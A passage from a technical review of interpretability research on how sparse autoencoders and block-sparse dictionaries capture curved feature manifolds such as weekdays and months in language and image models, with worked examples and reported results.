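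Steering with single atoms has also been disappointing. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported in *AxBench* that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to each atom covering only a local patch of the manifold, so that adding more of it pushes the activation off the manifold instead of along it. This is plausible for weekdays or temperatures, where straight paths gave erratic results in other experiments. It can't be the whole explanation, because single directions found by other methods sometimes steer very well, as with refusal. Even for a concept with only one direction, the texts that activate an atom may also be a poor guide to how adding it changes the model's behavior.

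### Mendel's argument about position

In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel argues more broadly, from splitting and the weekday circle, that a list of features doesn't fully describe an activation space. He imagines someone building a working copy of the space from plain-word descriptions of 100 million features and the rule that each activation is the sum of the vectors for the features present. If that person chose arbitrary, nearly perpendicular vectors, Mendel argues, the copy would lose information that is useful to a model, such as the order of the weekdays. Giving them the SAE's whole decoder matrix would fix the copy but wouldn't count as an explanation, since nobody understands what information the matrix contains.

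Mendel's other evidence comes from UMAPs, two-dimensional maps that place similar atoms close together. If the list of features explained everything important, these maps should look random, but they show elaborate patterns. Mendel suspects that researchers noticed circles first because circles are flat, easy to plot and familiar from work on modular addition. More complicated arrangements may be common but harder to see.

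The argument may have a gap, because someone defending superposition could, as Mendel allows, add the correlations between features to the description. The studies of word statistics suggest that such correlations are enough to put the months in order, so they might account for much of the arrangement. Mendel would reply that a table of correlations among millions of features may be no easier to understand than the decoder matrix.

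Another thought experiment raises doubt about whether the atoms are the right units. In a space where the distance between any two sentences matched the difference in their meanings, sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other boats and near sentences about other blue things. An SAE could do well by assigning atoms to these clusters, even though the clusters are only a by-product of the distances. Mendel thinks the missing theory could be a collection of explanations for different shapes or an addition to superposition, but gives a substantial probability to a theory that replaces superposition.

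### Finding the atoms that belong together

Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles when they clustered atoms by cosine similarity, a method that relies on atoms on the same manifold pointing in similar directions. But atoms that capture a manifold together may be perpendicular, since perpendicular atoms span a subspace efficiently. When atoms tile a manifold instead, clustering works only if the tiles are fine enough for neighbouring atoms to be similar.

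Bhalla and colleagues instead group atoms by when they fire. Simply counting how often two atoms fire together can be misleading, because an atom that fires on 90% of all inputs also fires on about 90% of the inputs that activate any unrelated atom. Two atoms may also fire together only because each tends to fire with a third.

The model behind the couplings J, which physicists developed to study magnets and call the *Ising model*, handles both problems. It records each atom's state s as 1 if the atom is active and −1 if it isn't, and gives a whole pattern of states the probability

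p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J(a, b)·s(a)·s(b) + Σ h(a)·s(a) )

where the left-hand sum runs over pairs of atoms. The number h(a) accounts for how often atom a fires overall. An atom that fires on 90% of inputs and is independent of all the others has h = ½·ln 9 ≈ 1.1, and all its couplings J are zero. In general, J(a, b) is zero exactly when atoms a and b are independent once the states of all other atoms are known.

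Suppose atoms A and B have a coupling of 1, B and C have a coupling of 1, and A and C have none. If every h is zero, the correlation between A and B is 0.76. The correlation between A and C is still 0.58, all of it through B, so correlation alone can make two atoms look directly linked when their coupling is zero.

A dictionary with 32,768 atoms has about 537 million pairs and far too many possible patterns to compute the probabilities exactly. The method therefore uses an approximation that predicts each atom's state from the states of the others. A community-detection algorithm then searches for groups of strongly coupled atoms, which can place A and C in the same group through their couplings to B. The algorithm ignores the signs of the couplings because atoms that tile a manifold often exclude each other. As a final check, the coefficients of each group should vary mainly along a few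 principal components.

A zero coupling means no direct dependence only if every pattern of active and inactive atoms is possible. A TopK SAE violates this condition because exactly k atoms fire on every input, so each atom that fires leaves one fewer place for the others. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active atoms per input, so it comes closer to meeting the condition. Bhalla and colleagues used a BatchTopK SAE for their search in Llama.

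### Known concepts and a new one

One test compared ways of measuring similarity between atoms, using the three most relevant atoms for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature). Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed to separate the three groups. Ising couplings separated them clearly, but so did the probability that one atom fires given that another does. The test used only nine atoms, chosen using labels, so it gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to this simpler measure.

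The full search, which used no labels, found groups of atoms for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold of scientific uncertainty that the researchers hadn't been looking for. This manifold tracks how much measurement error or imprecision a scientific text describes, and they present it as an example of how the method can generate hypotheses. They report steering experiments for several known concepts but not for this one, so it is unclear whether Llama uses it.

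Bhalla and colleagues call recovery from a trained SAE "possible but unreliable" and recommend treating it as "a workaround, not a solution". Atoms that respond to several concepts blur the groups. Dilution makes this worse because it mixes positive and negative couplings within a manifold, leaving no clear community to find. The method should therefore work worst in the state that Bhalla and colleagues think real SAEs are in. Goodfire says elsewhere that processing an SAE's directions after training probably isn't the most efficient approach.

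Outside researchers have had similar trouble. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tried correlations and Ising-style couplings on SAEs for image models "without great success". They also ran a controlled test with 128 artificial features, half straight and half curved. The best single atom for each feature recovered 36% of its variance on average. Two methods of grouping atoms raised this to 60% and 65%. When features tended to occur together, these figures fell to 41% and 59%. The method with the smaller drop uses partial correlations, which adjust for the other atoms much as Ising couplings do.

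### Other encoders and other atoms

Some newer SAEs select their atoms differently. The matching-pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* picks one atom, subtracts its contribution from the activation, then picks the next atom to fit what remains. Later choices can therefore depend on earlier ones, which is designed to recover features that form hierarchies.

Matching pursuit can use more atoms than necessary. The toy dictionary rebuilt (3.8, 2.4) as 2·(1, 0) + 3·(0.6, 0.8), leaving its third atom, (0, −1), unused. Matching pursuit starts with the second atom, which has the largest dot product with the activation, and gives it a coefficient of 4.2. That is too much and leaves a remainder of (1.28, −0.96), so the encoder adds 1.28 of the first atom and 0.96 of the third. The reconstruction is exact but uses three atoms instead of two. Jerpelea and Ananthram similarly warn that subtracting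 atoms greedily encourages a new way of combining features within atoms. Each atom is also still a single direction, so a circle still requires several of them.

Dooms and Gauderis proposed bilinear autoencoders in 2025 as a way to find manifolds. These autoencoders replace the linear readout with a quadratic one, built from products of two weighted sums. A quadratic function can recognise a whole circle. If p and q span the weekday plane and the days lie on a circle of radius 1, then (p·x)² + (q·x)² equals 1 for every day and 0 for an activation with no weekday. This value reveals whether a weekday is present, but not which one.

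### Blocks instead of single directions

The most direct solution is to make each unit of the dictionary a small subspace. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call such a dictionary a *block-sparse featurizer*. Its coefficients come in blocks of equal size, and the encoder keeps the k blocks with the largest norms. Suppose that three two-dimensional blocks have the coefficients

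(0.6, −0.8), (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0.2)

The three blocks have norms of 1, 0.9 and 0.22. With k = 1, the encoder keeps both numbers in the first block and sets the others to zero. A weekday circle of radius 1 fits into a single block because the coefficients (cos θ, sin θ) have a norm of 1 for every day. The norm then measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block gives its value. Two directions are enough here because the coefficients can be negative.

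Fel and colleagues tested three versions on sums of artificial manifolds. A single block recovered between 93% and 97% of a manifold's variance on average, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK SAE. The gap is partly due to the comparison itself, because one atom with a non-negative coefficient can explain at most a quarter of the variance of a circle around the origin. A fair test should also let the SAE use groups of atoms. When Jerpelea and Ananthram did this, their block-sparse featurizer recovered 77% of the variance, still more than the grouped atoms. Its score stayed the same when features tended to occur together.

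Blocks can also describe activations more compactly. Specifying ten active blocks out of 1,000, each with three directions, takes 78 bits, while specifying 30 active atoms out of 3,000 takes 239. Fel and colleagues measured total description length, which adds these bits to those needed for the coefficients, the remaining error and the dictionary. For the image model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Blocks used only about three dimensions on average even when they had 16 available.

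Fel and colleagues also studied the curve-detecting neurons in the image model Inception-v1 that had puzzled Olah and Batson. A single 16-dimensional block responded to curves of every orientation. As a curve turned through 360°, 59% of the block's variance followed a pattern that completed one cycle, 18% a pattern that completed two, and 12% one that completed three. Harmonics of the same kind add ripples to the circle of months. The researchers think that neurons which respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180° are responding to the two-cycle pattern.

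### Subspaces in GPT-2 and Mistral

Fel and colleagues' experiments on trained networks all use image models, but Dalili and Mahdavi tested a similar design on language models. Their *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder* (SASA) also keeps the groups with the largest norms. It adds a penalty that shrinks unused dimensions within each group, so a group can have fewer effective dimensions than its maximum. On GPT-2 small, they used 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 active groups allowed per token, and compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had the same total number of directions. The middle column gives the best result among these three SAEs.

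| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Complete absorption of first letters (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption in concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy at identifying a family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Preservation of GPT-2's predictions | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The concept families include weekdays, months, colours and countries. Identifying a member means, for example, telling which weekday a text mentions from the units that best detect weekdays in general. Selecting units this way favours SASA, because if an SAE has one atom for "some weekday" and others for particular days, the selection may pick the general atom and leave out the specific ones.

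SASA's success with first letters also gives only weak support to the manifold account of absorption. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six directions to two, average absorption for first letters rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, far below the BatchTopK SAE's 25.3%. So most of the improvement on letters doesn't depend on having many dimensions per group. For concept families, the same change raised absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, so the extra dimensions seem to matter much more there.

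SASA's groups scored lower than single atoms on automatic descriptions, which is a drawback. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may not fit a group that combines several related values. Their test also used only the group's overall strength, so it ignored the information about position that makes a group useful. Bhalla and colleagues argue, though, that labels for single atoms are often unsatisfying because each atom shows only part of a manifold.

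In Mistral 7B, one group contained all the months in calendar order around a ring. Adding a vector from this group's subspace to the activation raised the probability of a month name as the next token from 5.6% to 78.7%. Random vectors of the same length raised it to at most 5.9%. In prompts where a month was likely, removing the activation's component in the subspace lowered the probability from 86.1% to 40.9%. So the subspace affects whether the model predicts a month. But the experiment measured the total probability of all month names, so it doesn't show that moving within the group changes one month into another. It also didn't compare the group with single SAE atoms, which would have tested the manifold explanation for weak steering.

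### Blocks that split and merge

Block-sparse dictionaries can still split a manifold between blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten of them on the same artificial data with different random seeds. Straight segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always ended up in one block each, but other shapes were sometimes divided between two. Every feature occupied a single block in at least one run. Matching the number of blocks to the number of features didn't prevent the splits.

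When a feature did split, the two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace, unlike the tiles of an SAE, which cover different stretches of the curve. Early in training, both blocks learned the feature's strongest directions. Later, each specialised in what the other missed, so the training objective did not favour removing either. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand why this happens.

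Their remedy, *Tournament Top-K*, goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already accepted. If two blocks keep competing for the same feature, the one accepted more often eventually excludes the other for good. On data in which features tended to occur together, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

Choosing the size of the blocks is harder. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight features sharing one three-dimensional block. They tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but none of the four selection rules matched features with blocks of the right size. Some rules selected the larger blocks too often, and others the smaller ones. Dictionaries for language models probably need a wide range of block sizes, since refusal can have a single direction while the character count in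 Claude 3.5 Haiku curves through about six dimensions. Concepts also share blocks in GPT-2, where one of SASA's six-dimensional groups responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. A researcher who finds that group still has to separate them.
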